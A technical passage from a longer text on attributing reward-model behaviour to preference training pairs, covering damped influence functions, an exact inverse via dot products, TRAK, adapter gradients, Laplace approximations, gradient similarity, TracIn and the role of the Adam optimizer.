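More generally, the inverse divides the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature μ by μ + λ. Where μ is much larger than λ, the inverse shrinks the gradient in proportion to the curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this as down-weighting directions in which small changes "would strongly alter the model's predictions". Where μ is much smaller than λ, the inverse divides by λ alone, and the score reduces to a multiple of gradient similarity, the plain dot product of the two gradients. λ therefore sets the level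 below which the method stops correcting for curvature.

Damping also gives the score a meaning when training hasn't reached a minimum. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) describe the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact answer to a modified question, the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the trained weights, whether or not they have converged, and gives one example a small extra weight. It penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and also changes to its weights, by λ/2 times the squared distance. For comparisons, the output penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new preference probabilities, whose second derivative in the margin is p(1−p). The score then describes a small adjustment to the existing model. Grosse and colleagues leave open whether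 this matches the result of retraining from scratch.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a Bayesian version of the influence function that replaces the inverse with random samples of nearby weights. λ reappears there, where it sets how strongly the samples are tied to the trained weights.

There is no standard value for λ. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on fine-tuned language models, using a damping of 10⁻¹² for one method and a thousandth of the average curvature for another. Since the choice can determine the ranking of saturated pairs, it is sensible to compute scores at several values and see which pairs stay near the top.

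### An exact inverse from dot products

Each pair adds to G a multiple of a single outer product, which is curved in only one direction. With n pairs, G can be curved in at most n directions. Min and colleagues trained 42 million adapter weights on 15,000 comparisons, so G is flat in at least 99.96% of the directions in their weight space.

This makes the inverse much easier to compute. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the gradient differences of the n training pairs, and let W be the diagonal matrix of their weights pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so that G = DᵀWD/n. Write J for W^½D, the same rows scaled by √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)). The Woodbury identity, a standard result of linear algebra, gives

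(G + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [ I − Jᵀ (JJᵀ + nλI)⁻¹ J ]

The matrix inside the inner inverse is only n × n, so there is no need to form a matrix with one row per weight. The entries of the n × n matrix are dot products between the scaled gradient differences, with nλ added to the diagonal.

A related identity gives the scores of all the training pairs at once. Let K = DDᵀ be the matrix of dot products between the unscaled gradient differences, and let E be the diagonal matrix of the errors 1−pᵢ. For a query quantity with gradient ∇Q,

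scores = n E (KW + nλI)⁻¹ D∇Q

The vector D∇Q holds the dot product of the query gradient with each Δgᵢ. If the query is a margin, ∇Q is simply Δg_q.

A small case shows the calculation and why curvature matters. Take three weights and two training pairs with gradient differences (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), each with a margin of zero. Then both errors are 0.5, both weights in W are 0.25, and K = [2 1; 1 2]. Let λ = 0.125, so that nλ = 0.25. The query is the margin of a held-out pair with gradient difference (1, 0, 0), whose dot products with the training pairs are 1 and 0. The matrix to invert is

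KW + nλI = [0.75 0.25; 0.25 0.75]

and the results are 1.5 for the pair (1, 1, 0) and −0.5 for (0, 1, 1). Inverting the full three-by-three matrix gives the same numbers.

The pair (0, 1, 1) shares no model weight with the query, so gradient similarity would give it no influence. It affects the query through the other training pair, (1, 1, 0). Upweighting (0, 1, 1) in the loss raises the model's second weight, which also raises the margin of (1, 1, 0). The loss on (1, 1, 0) then pushes the first weight up less, so that weight falls, and the query's margin falls with it.

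The identity is common in optimisation. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) uses it to compute training steps with an amount of computation that depends mainly on the number of data points. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) applies the same idea to influence between examples, and notes that the inversion is exact and needs no approximation to the curvature.

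For 15,000 pairs, K has 225 million entries and takes up 0.9 gigabytes in 4-byte numbers, compared with seven petabytes for the full Hessian of the adapter weights. Solving the system takes about 10¹² multiplications. Filling in K takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or a couple of minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The gradients take up more space, at 2.4 terabytes, but they don't all have to be in memory at once, because each dot product is a sum over weights. One can load the gradients of all 15,000 pairs for 100,000 weights at a time, about 6 gigabytes, and add that slice's contribution to K before loading the next. This way, each number is read only once. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* recommends a similar procedure, one layer at a time. For each new query, one then has to compute its gradient, take the dot products with the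 stored gradients, and solve again with the same matrix.

The memory needed to store K grows with the square of the number of pairs. K would take 97 gigabytes for the 155,577 Arena comparisons that Driss and colleagues relabelled, and four terabytes for a million comparisons. Beyond a few hundred thousand pairs, it makes more sense to approximate the curvature using the network's structure, as EK-FAC does with small matrices for each layer.

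The result is exact only for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix at the trained weights. But it removes the error that comes from approximating the inverse, so it is also a good standard for checking approximations that need less computation.

The flat directions do not affect the scores of training pairs. The inverse multiplies the query gradient by 1/λ in those directions, but every training gradient lies in the span of the Δgᵢ, so its dot product with that part of the query is zero. This holds whether a pair is removed or relabelled, because both use the same Δgᵢ. But the gradient of a comparison being considered for addition to the data can have a large component in the flat directions, and its score then depends heavily on λ.

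### TRAK

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) compresses the gradients so that the same calculation requires less computation. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) developed it for classifiers. They turn a neural network into a logistic regression because statisticians have long had a good formula for how removing one data point affects a logistic regression.

The conversion to logistic regression requires a model output whose loss has the logistic form. For a classifier, Park and colleagues chose the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)). For a comparison, the log-odds of the recorded label is the margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss already has this form. Replacing the margin with its linear approximation around the trained weights gives a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradient differences Δgᵢ.

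Those inputs have one entry per weight, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix P with s columns, where s is a few thousand:

φᵢ = PᵀΔgᵢ

A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that random projections approximately preserve dot products, and the exact solve uses only dot products. For 15,000 pairs and s = 4,000, the projected gradients take up 240 megabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes. The random matrix would take up 672 gigabytes for 42 million weights. Park and colleagues avoid storing such matrices with a program that regenerates the random numbers as needed. Because projection is linear, one can also project the two reward gradients separately and subtract the results, provided that both use the same P.

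The formula for removing a data point from a logistic regression, with the projected gradients as inputs, is

(1−pₖ) φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹φₖ / (1 − hₖ)

where Φ has the φᵢ as its rows and φ_q is the projection of the query pair's Δg. The quantity hₖ = pₖ(1−pₖ) φₖᵀ(ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹φₖ, the pair's leverage, accounts for the curvature that disappears along with the pair. In the example with 100 comparisons and one weight, the influence function predicts that removing a dissenting comparison raises the weight by 0.100. Dividing by 1 − h changes this to 0.101, and the true value is 0.105.

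TRAK drops both the leverage and W. For a single model, its score is

TRAK score of k = (1−pₖ) φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φₖ

A positive score means that the training pair raises the query's margin. Yu and colleagues solve an equivalent version, with a little damping, using the n-by-n matrix ΦΦᵀ. Their version is the exact solve above with K replaced by its projected approximation and W by the identity matrix.

Without W, pairs with the same Δg add the same curvature, even if some are saturated. In the table's one-weight model, the score becomes 1−p, up to a constant, so saturated pairs lose their influence without any damping. Badly fitted pairs still score higher than well-fitted ones, unlike with the empirical Fisher.

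Park and colleagues dropped W because the influence scores were more accurate without it, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute the LDS, they summed the influence scores in random subsets of the training data, retrained on each subset, and took the rank correlation between the sums and the retrained models' outputs. On images of cats and dogs, TRAK had an LDS of 0.499. Putting W back lowered it to 0.403, or to 0.430 when the leverage was also included. Removing the error factor 1−p lowered it to 0.391, and removing the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056, so almost all of the method's accuracy depended on having some correction for curvature.

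The result for W may not carry over to reward models. The image classifiers trained for 100 epochs, long enough to saturate many examples, so with W included the curvature comes mostly from the few unsaturated ones. A reward model trained for one pass has more moderate margins. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the weight p(1−p) varies by less than a factor of three, so including W should help or hurt less. Computing both versions takes negligible extra compute.

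The error factor is more contentious. Yu and colleagues got better results with language models by removing it. On FTRACE-TREX, a dataset for tracing facts to training documents, they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts traced to those documents fell by 8% with the error factor and by 40% without it. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the tests differ. When many documents teach the same fact, the model predicts it with confidence and the error on each document is small. Deleting any one of them then has little effect, but deleting all of them has a large one. The random subsets used to compute the LDS seldom leave out the whole group.

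For comparisons, removing the error factor is the same as dividing the score by 1−p, which gives the ranking for relabelling. Removing it is worth trying when looking for a whole group of pairs that gave the model some habit, but an estimate of the effect of removing one pair needs the factor. Part of the gain that Yu and colleagues found may also be specific to documents, where removing the factor shifts weight between words within one example. A comparison has only one error for the whole pair, so no such shift occurs.

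Projection also adds error to each dot product, typically about 1/√s of the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 1.6% for s = 4,000. This is negligible for closely related pairs, but it can exceed the true dot product of unrelated ones. A larger s reduces this error, but in Park and colleagues' tests the LDS rose with s only up to a point and then fell. They suggest that a smaller s also acts as regularisation, much as damping does.

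Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed each step separately. They found that the formula for removing a point adds almost no error, but the error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence itself. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking, but it separates strong influences from weak ones if s is large enough. In a simulation with 200 weights, they divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. The true ratio was 1.66. TRAK's estimates gave 1.42 with s = 150, 0.89 with s = 50 and 0.42 with s = 20, where many strong influences were indistinguishable from weak ones.

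Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer weights than training examples, so this standard may not apply to a model with 42 million weights and 15,000 training pairs. By this standard, s = 4,000 would be far too small, since it is only a ten-thousandth of the number of weights. However, the gradients of 15,000 pairs span at most 15,000 dimensions, and the accuracy of their projected dot products depends on s and hardly at all on the number of weights. It is reasonable to trust TRAK's highest scores more than the order of the pairs in the middle.

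TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, typically half. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, and no training example explains the difference. The subsets also help with redundant data, because a pair matters more in a model that never saw its near-duplicates. Park and colleagues average the error factors separately from the rest of the formula and then multiply the two averages. On the cat and dog images, the LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100. They also set small scores to zero, but this helped only with more than two classes, so it is probably unnecessary for comparisons.

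Training ten reward models on half the data each takes as much compute as five ordinary training runs, which is feasible with LoRA but no longer a small amount. Saved checkpoints can partly replace separate runs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. The checkpoints shouldn't come from too early in training, since models stopped after one epoch gave 0.100 and models stopped after 25 gave 0.308. Those classifiers started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a trained language model, so stopping after one epoch may hurt it less.

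## Which weights are differentiated: the reward head, the adapters or the whole network

The gradient difference Δg has one entry for each weight included in the calculation. Whoever computes the scores chooses these weights and can leave out some that training changed. A dot product is a sum over weights, so leaving out a layer removes that layer's term from every gradient similarity. With a curvature correction, the layers' contributions no longer simply add up, and the score estimates how the model would respond if only the chosen weights could change and the others kept their trained values.

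The choice matters a great deal for storage. These are the sizes for Llama-3-8B and 15,000 comparisons, with four bytes per number:

| Weights | Number of weights | One gradient | All gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | 4,096 | 16 KB | 0.25 GB |
| Adapters at rank 16 | 42 million | 160 MB | 2.4 TB |
| Whole network | 8 billion | 32 GB | 480 TB |

### The reward head alone

For the reward head, Δg is the difference between the two internal states, here written Δh, and there is no reward curvature. If everything below the head stays fixed, the Hessian is therefore exactly

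H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) ΔhᵢΔhᵢᵀ

If only the reward head is differentiated, the Hessian for Llama-3-8B takes up 67 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds. A forward pass produces the internal states, so no backpropagation is necessary. The loss is also convex in the head's weights, so one can train the head to a minimum and test any estimate by refitting.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on an even simpler Bradley-Terry model, the kind that ranks chatbots. Each chatbot has one score, and Δg for a vote is +1 for one of the two chatbots compared, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change which chatbot ranks first. To find it, they computed each vote's influence on the gap between two chatbots' scores,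 removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the model.

Removing just 2 of 57,477 human votes changed the ranking on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the same version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on ideas for C++ projects. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Such upsets have an error 1−p close to 1, and therefore large gradients. The ranking in MT-bench, which has carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was more robust and changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the ranking based on NBA basketball results.

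The refits confirmed the predicted change in all nine datasets. Random deletion had much less effect. Removing a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, left the same chatbot in first place in 77 of 100 trials.

Nine successes out of nine is good evidence that a sum of influence scores can identify a small set of comparisons with a large joint effect, but it doesn't show that the method finds every such set. Huang and colleagues warn of masking, where several votes matter jointly but none looks influential while the others remain. The test was also easy, with an exact Hessian and few parameters. The influence formula in their appendix includes a factor of p(1−p) that the standard derivation doesn't produce. Using it would shrink the scores of upsets most.

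The result also depended on how close the top two chatbots were. After all games of the second-place chatbot were deleted, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2. Similarly, a few comparisons should be able to decide which of two responses with nearly equal rewards a reward model ranks higher, even if they barely affect the model otherwise.

Head-only scores miss part of a pair's influence because training a real reward model changes its features as well as its head. Suppose the margin is w·v·z, where z is a difference between the two responses, v is an earlier weight that sets how strongly the network represents that difference, and w is the head's weight on the resulting feature. With w = 1, v = 0.1 and z = 1, the gradient is 0.1 for the head and 1 for the earlier weight. Training on this pair would mainly change v, and the head accounts for only about 1% of the gradient's squared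 length. Pairs of programs that differ by a single bug are probably often of this kind.

Xie and colleagues found a strong correlation between the distance between two internal states and the length of the full Δg. This is only partly reassuring, because two gradients that are long in both calculations can still point in similar directions in the head and opposite directions elsewhere.

### Choosing comparisons with the head's Fisher matrix

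The head's Hessian, which is also its Fisher matrix, requires no labels once there is a model to supply p, so it can help to decide which pairs are worth sending to annotators. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, select pairs by D-optimality, a criterion from the classical theory of experimental design. They look for a batch C with the largest possible determinant

det Σ_{i in C} pᵢ(1−pᵢ) ΔhᵢΔhᵢᵀ

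The inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the head's estimated weights, so the weights are less uncertain when the matrix has a larger determinant. The factor p(1−p) favours pairs whose winner is uncertain, and the outer products favour pairs that differ a lot and in varied ways.

Because there are too many possible batches to try them all, the method attaches a weight to every candidate pair, differentiates the determinant with respect to each weight, and selects the pairs with the largest derivatives. By a standard identity, the derivative is proportional to p(1−p) ΔhᵀM⁻¹Δh, where M is the matrix for the whole pool of candidates. That expression is the pair's leverage, which also appears in the formula for removing a point from a logistic regression. The method therefore selects pairs whose labels would be hard to replace with information from the rest of the pool.

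One study compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using embeddings from three language models with two to eight billion weights. A small network with three hidden layers turned each embedding into a reward. The network was retrained after each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, then tested on how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. D-optimality and a variant that accounts for earlier labels gave better and more stable results than the alternatives, which included picking the pairs closest to p = 0.5 and maximising the determinant without the factor p(1−p).

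Retraining changed every layer of the small network, so the curvature of its last layer was evidently informative about the whole network. But the embeddings beneath it stayed fixed, and another reward model, not people, supplied the labels. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the last layer works well because the embeddings are already close to linear features, and they list the dependence on good embeddings as a limitation. The case for head-only curvature is therefore weaker when training also changes the language model.

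The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents Fisher-based selection as more principled than rules of thumb. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights, not confined to the last layer. It updates its estimate with an extended Kalman filter, a method for combining successive noisy measurements.

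### Gradients of the adapters

In a layer with LoRA, the weight matrix is W = W₀ + sBA, where W₀ is the frozen matrix. If the rank is k, A has k rows and B has k columns. The scaling factor s is usually α/k, where α is a hyperparameter.

Let Δ_W be the gradient difference for the full matrix W, arranged as a matrix of the same shape. By the chain rule, the gradient differences for the two factors are

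- for B: s Δ_W Aᵀ
- for A: s Bᵀ Δ_W

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially changes nothing. At that point, the gradient for A is zero for every pair, and the gradient for B keeps only the part of the full weight matrix's gradient that remains after multiplication by the random matrix Aᵀ.

Two pairs can be unrelated in terms of the full weights but have identical gradients for an adapter of rank 1. Let the full weight matrix have one row and two columns, so that Δ_W is a vector of two numbers, and take two pairs with Δ_W equal to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot product of these vectors is 0. With s = 1, A = (1, 0) and B = 0, however, both pairs have a gradient of 1 for B and 0 for A, because the adapter's gradient then depends only on the first coordinate of Δ_W.

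Training reduces the problem, because the gradient for A becomes nonzero once B is no longer zero. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) describes LESS, a data-selection method that takes gradients from adapters already trained on a random part of the data. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) also starts with a short warm-up run. For a reward model trained with LoRA, the finished adapters are the natural choice.

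Even then, the scores depend on how the product BA is split between B and A. In the example, B = 2 with A = (1, 0) and B = 0.5 with A = (4, 0) give the same product and therefore the same reward model, but the cosine of the two pairs' gradients is 0.11 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. The gradient for B is proportional to A, so a large A gives more weight to the directions that A already uses. A curvature correction partly offsets this, because rescaling the factors also changes the curvature. Damping brings back some of the dependence, because it adds the same λ to the curvature for every weight.

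The scaling factor s also changes the effect of damping. For fixed A and B, doubling s doubles every adapter gradient and quadruples the dot products between gradients. Without damping, the curvature also quadruples and the changes cancel, but with damping, doubling s has the same effect as dividing λ by four. A value of λ from one LoRA configuration therefore can't be reused in another without adjustment.

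With rank k, small changes in A and B can alter W in at most k(n_in + n_out − k) independent directions, where W has n_in columns and n_out rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 130,816 directions out of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Parts of Δ_W outside these directions do not affect the score.

The choice of layers also matters. Min and colleagues had 42 million adapter weights, which matches rank-16 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B. At the same rank, adapters on the attention matrices alone would have 13.6 million weights, and the scores would include nothing from the feed-forward layers. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) put adapters only on the attention matrices of a Llama-3.2-1B reward model, at rank 8, and they count about 1.2 million weights.

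These limits don't make adapter scores wrong for a reward model trained with the same adapters. Training could not change the frozen weights, so their gradients are irrelevant to a comparison's effect. If training also changed the reward head, the calculation should include its gradient, which adds very little computation. But the scores describe only that training setup. A different rank or set of layers would give a different reward model, and the same comparison could affect it differently.

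### Evidence from Laplace approximations

Work on uncertainty in reward models suggests that one can estimate the curvature of the loss in the adapter weights well enough to be useful. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher matrix summed over the training data. This covariance is the same inverse that appears in the influence formula, apart from a factor of n and a matching rescaling of λ. The variance of a reward with gradient g is gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g, which is, apart from sign and scale, an influence score with the same gradient in both places.

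*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, a method it called Laplace-LoRA. The method covers about six million adapter weights, compared with about a billion attention weights in an earlier approach. Laplace-LoRA still needs further approximations, as *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. It treats each layer separately and represents the layer's Fisher matrix by two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.

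Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used Laplace-LoRA on a reward model with 70 million weights and adapters of rank 8. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, provided the labels and served as the standard of quality. A language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small reward model chose the best of n responses. As n grew, the small model's score for the chosen response kept rising, but the larger model's score eventually started to fall because the small model was increasingly picking responses that it overrated.

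Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from each reward reduced the problem. Ensembles of reward models also helped, and adding the Laplace penalty to an ensemble helped further. The estimated curvature must therefore contain information about where the training comparisons provide little evidence.

This is still indirect evidence for influence scores, because a penalty can work if it is merely larger for unfamiliar responses than for familiar ones, whereas influence scores also require the correct sign and order for thousands of products. Yang and colleagues did not check their variances against an exact inverse, although the exact solve from dot products would make this possible for a model of this size. The variance of a single reward also includes uncertainty about the level shared by all rewards for a prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. The variance of a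 margin, ΔgᵀΣΔg, where Σ is the covariance matrix, excludes this uncertainty and would be closer to what influence estimates require.

### The whole network

If developers trained all the weights of a reward model, computing the corresponding influence score requires the gradients for all of them. For 15,000 pairs and eight billion weights, filling in the matrix of dot products between the pairs' gradients takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, or two and a half hours at 10¹⁴ per second. But the gradients are too large to store, so in practice one has to compress each one as soon as it is computed.

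Another option is to attach new adapters to the finished model with B = 0, which leaves the model unchanged. The adapters' gradients are then a random compression of the full gradients of the adapted matrices. On average over the random A, the dot product of two compressed gradients is proportional to the dot product of the full gradients. For a single matrix at rank 16, the typical error can be as much as 35% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, but the errors partly cancel when summed over the 224 adapted matrices of Llama-3-8B. Adapters used this way approximate the full calculation with less computation, and they omit only the matrices without adapters, such as the token embeddings.

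One could train a separate LoRA reward model on the same comparisons and use its influence scores to explain the fully trained model. Those scores can be accurate for the LoRA model but miss how a comparison affected the fully trained one. If a group of comparisons taught the full model something that required weight changes the adapters cannot represent, the LoRA model may never have learned it, and its scores then cannot identify the comparisons responsible.

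Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, report a mismatch between full-gradient and adapter-gradient scores for language models. They trained a small, fast model to predict the cosine between adapter gradients, which they treated as the correct answer. They left the IProX method out of their comparison because its full-gradient scores track the adapter scores "too poorly", but they give no figure. According to *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), IProX estimates full gradients with a smaller, compressed copy of the model, and too much compression harms the estimates. The mismatch could therefore come from the compression, from the difference between adapter and full gradients, or from both.

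A direct test on a reward model would compute adapter and full-network gradients for a few hundred comparisons and correlate the resulting rankings for several queries. The test could use compressed gradients. When Kachler and colleagues compressed gradients to 65,536 numbers each, the rankings for individual queries had an average correlation of 0.97 with those from the uncompressed gradients. A much lower correlation between adapter and full-network rankings would therefore have to come mostly from the choice of weights.

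## Gradient similarity and conjugate gradients

For a given choice of weights to differentiate, the inverse Hessian is the part of an influence score that takes the most computation. Gradient similarity leaves it out and uses the dot product of the training and query gradients. The method of conjugate gradients computes the inverse Hessian's effect step by step, which takes far more computation. If stopped after one step, it ranks training pairs exactly as gradient similarity does.

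### The dot product of two pairs

Write p and Δg for a training pair, and p′ and Δg′ for a query pair. Each loss gradient is minus the error times the gradient difference, and the minus signs cancel:

∇ℓ · ∇ℓ′ = (1−p)(1−p′) Δg·Δg′

A positive value means that a small gradient step on the training pair lowers the query loss. The influence score uses the opposite sign convention, so a positive score means that the pair is harmful.

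The errors are always positive, so they affect only the size of the value, and the dot product of Δg and Δg′ determines its sign. Suppose a query pair has p′ = 0.6 and Δg′ = (1, 1). For a well-fitted training pair with p = 0.95 and Δg = (3, −1), the value is 0.05 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.04. For a badly fitted one with p = 0.2 and Δg = (−1, 0), it is 0.8 × 0.4 × (−1) = −0.32, which is eight times as large in magnitude even though the dot product is half as large.

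Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same expression for DPO, with gradients of log-probabilities in place of reward gradients. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs this way, split them into thirds by score and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third hurt the model, as expected. The middle third steadily lowered the loss on 300 test pairs, but the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it. A few test pairs gained very large margins, while the margins of many others shrank. The researchers attribute this to imperfect validation labels. Another likely reason is that the dot product predicts the effect of one small step, and training only on pairs that all push the model in the same direction can make it overshoot.

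They also found a way to avoid computing a gradient for every pair. Training a copy of the model on the validation pairs moves its weights roughly against the query gradient, so the drop in a training pair's loss from the original model to the copy approximates the dot product. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the loss drops and the dot products had a rank correlation of 0.80. With Llama-3.2-1B, computing the gradients took 10 hours, while the forward passes took 5 minutes, not counting the time to train the copy.

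Leaving out the curvature can also give an influence estimate the wrong sign. Koh and Liang show this for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image of the same digit as the query seems helpful, although many are harmful. Gradient differences have entries of both signs, so they don't make every such example seem helpful. A milder version of the error can occur when most chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in the same way, for example by being longer.

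Suppose the first weight responds to length, and the gradient differences are (5, 1) for the training pair and (5, −1) for the query. Their dot product is 24, although the pairs agree only on length. If the curvature is 25 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing each term by its curvature gives a corrected value of 25/25 − 1/1 = 0. This kind of bias seems common in practice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites a case where a gradient similarity search for harmful data returned lists, bullet points and maths questions. In a comparison, formatting that both responses share largely cancels, but a difference in length does not.

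### Cosine similarity

The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients otherwise get exaggerated scores. For two pairs, the cosine also removes both errors:

cos(∇ℓ, ∇ℓ′) = Δg·Δg′ / (‖Δg‖ ‖Δg′‖)

A pair with p = 0.999 thus gets the same score as one with p = 0.5 and the same Δg. Reversing a label changes only the sign of the cosine. Ordinary language modelling has no such exact cancellation, because each token in a response has its own error.

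Cosine similarity is therefore suitable for finding pairs that teach the model the same thing as the query, whether or not the model has already learned it, but it can't estimate how much a pair changed the model. Like dividing by the representation distance, it can also amplify noise in pairs of near-identical responses. The gradients of a query set are usually averaged before taking the cosine, so each query pair's weight in the average still depends on its error.

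The computed loss gradient for a fitted pair can be exactly zero in float16. At a margin of 20, for example, the error is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small for that format to represent. Backpropagating the margin instead of the loss gives Δg directly and avoids the problem.

### Summing over checkpoints

The final model may provide little information about the influence of a pair it fitted early in training. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measures a training example's effect at each step that used it. With learning rate η, a gradient step on the example lowers the query loss by about η ∇ℓ·∇ℓ′. The sum of these changes over all steps and examples approximately equals the total fall in the query loss during training. In a test on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes at each step had a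 correlation of 0.98.

Recomputing gradients at every step would amount to repeating the training run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints. For comparisons it is

TracIn score = Σ ηᵢ (1−pᵢ)(1−p′ᵢ) Δgᵢ·Δg′ᵢ

where i runs over the checkpoints. Suppose a training pair has margins of 0, 2 and 5 at three checkpoints. Its errors are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.007, so its average error is 31 times the final one. A mislabelled pair that the model memorised can therefore get a large score even though it looks harmless at the end. Cosine similarity also recovers the direction of such a pair's gradient, but it doesn't distinguish a pair that the model always found easy from one that it got wrong for most of the run.

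Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Gradients are tiny after convergence, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. Their formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. This fails for a reward model trained for one pass, where each pair contributes only one step. The closest approximation is a single term from the checkpoint nearest to that step. Summing over all checkpoints estimates the effect the pair would have had if training had visited it at each of them.

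TracIn can also help find wrong labels without a query set, by measuring each example's influence on its own loss. For a pair, this is the sum of ηᵢ(1−pᵢ)²‖Δgᵢ‖². Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 image dataset and ranked the training images by this measure, using only the last layer's gradients. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions with an exact inverse Hessian for that layer. For comparisons, the factor ‖Δg‖² would again give low scores to wrongly labeled pairs of similar responses.

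Results for real preference data are less encouraging. Driss and colleagues found that TRAK worked better than TracIn for selecting Arena comparisons. A single checkpoint can be a particularly poor guide to a whole training run. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), dot products from one checkpoint had a rank correlation of only 0.00 to 0.16 with scores obtained by differentiating through the training steps that followed.

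### Allowing for the optimizer

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum, and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. This gives every weight its own step size.

LESS, the data-selection method of Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), replaces each training example's gradient with Γ, the step Adam would take on that example. It scores the example by summing the cosine similarity between Γ and the query gradient over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. The checkpoints come from four epochs of LoRA training on a random 5% of the data, and random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Training on the top-ranked 5% of examples often gave better results than training on the full dataset.

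Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because their loss averages over tokens. This makes the gradients of long answers smaller, which biases the dot product towards short answers. A reward model's loss does not average over tokens, so this reason does not apply to comparisons. Dividing by the running average of squared gradients is still useful because it roughly corrects for curvature, separately for each weight.

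Momentum can outweigh the gradient of a saturated pair. With Adam's usual settings, the numerator of Γ is 0.9 times the old momentum plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If the old momentum is (0.1, 0), it contributes (0.09, 0). Two pairs with an error of 0.001 and gradient differences of (0, 1) and (0, −1) add only (0, −0.0001) and (0, 0.0001). Their Adam steps are almost identical, so LESS gives both nearly the same score, although their gradients point in opposite directions. The momentum also prevents the error from cancelling in the cosine. For comparisons, it makes more sense to leave out the momentum, divide Δg by Adam's step-size factors and then take the cosine.

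There is good evidence that influence estimates are more accurate when they model the optimizer. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from one training step, retrained from there and compared the results with scores that follow an example's effect through the rest of training. For Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the true effects, depending on the learning rate. Scores that modelled AdamW had correlations of 0.28 to 0.67. These tests did not involve comparisons, but nothing about the Bradley-Terry loss would make the optimizer less important.

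### Solving for the curvature correction

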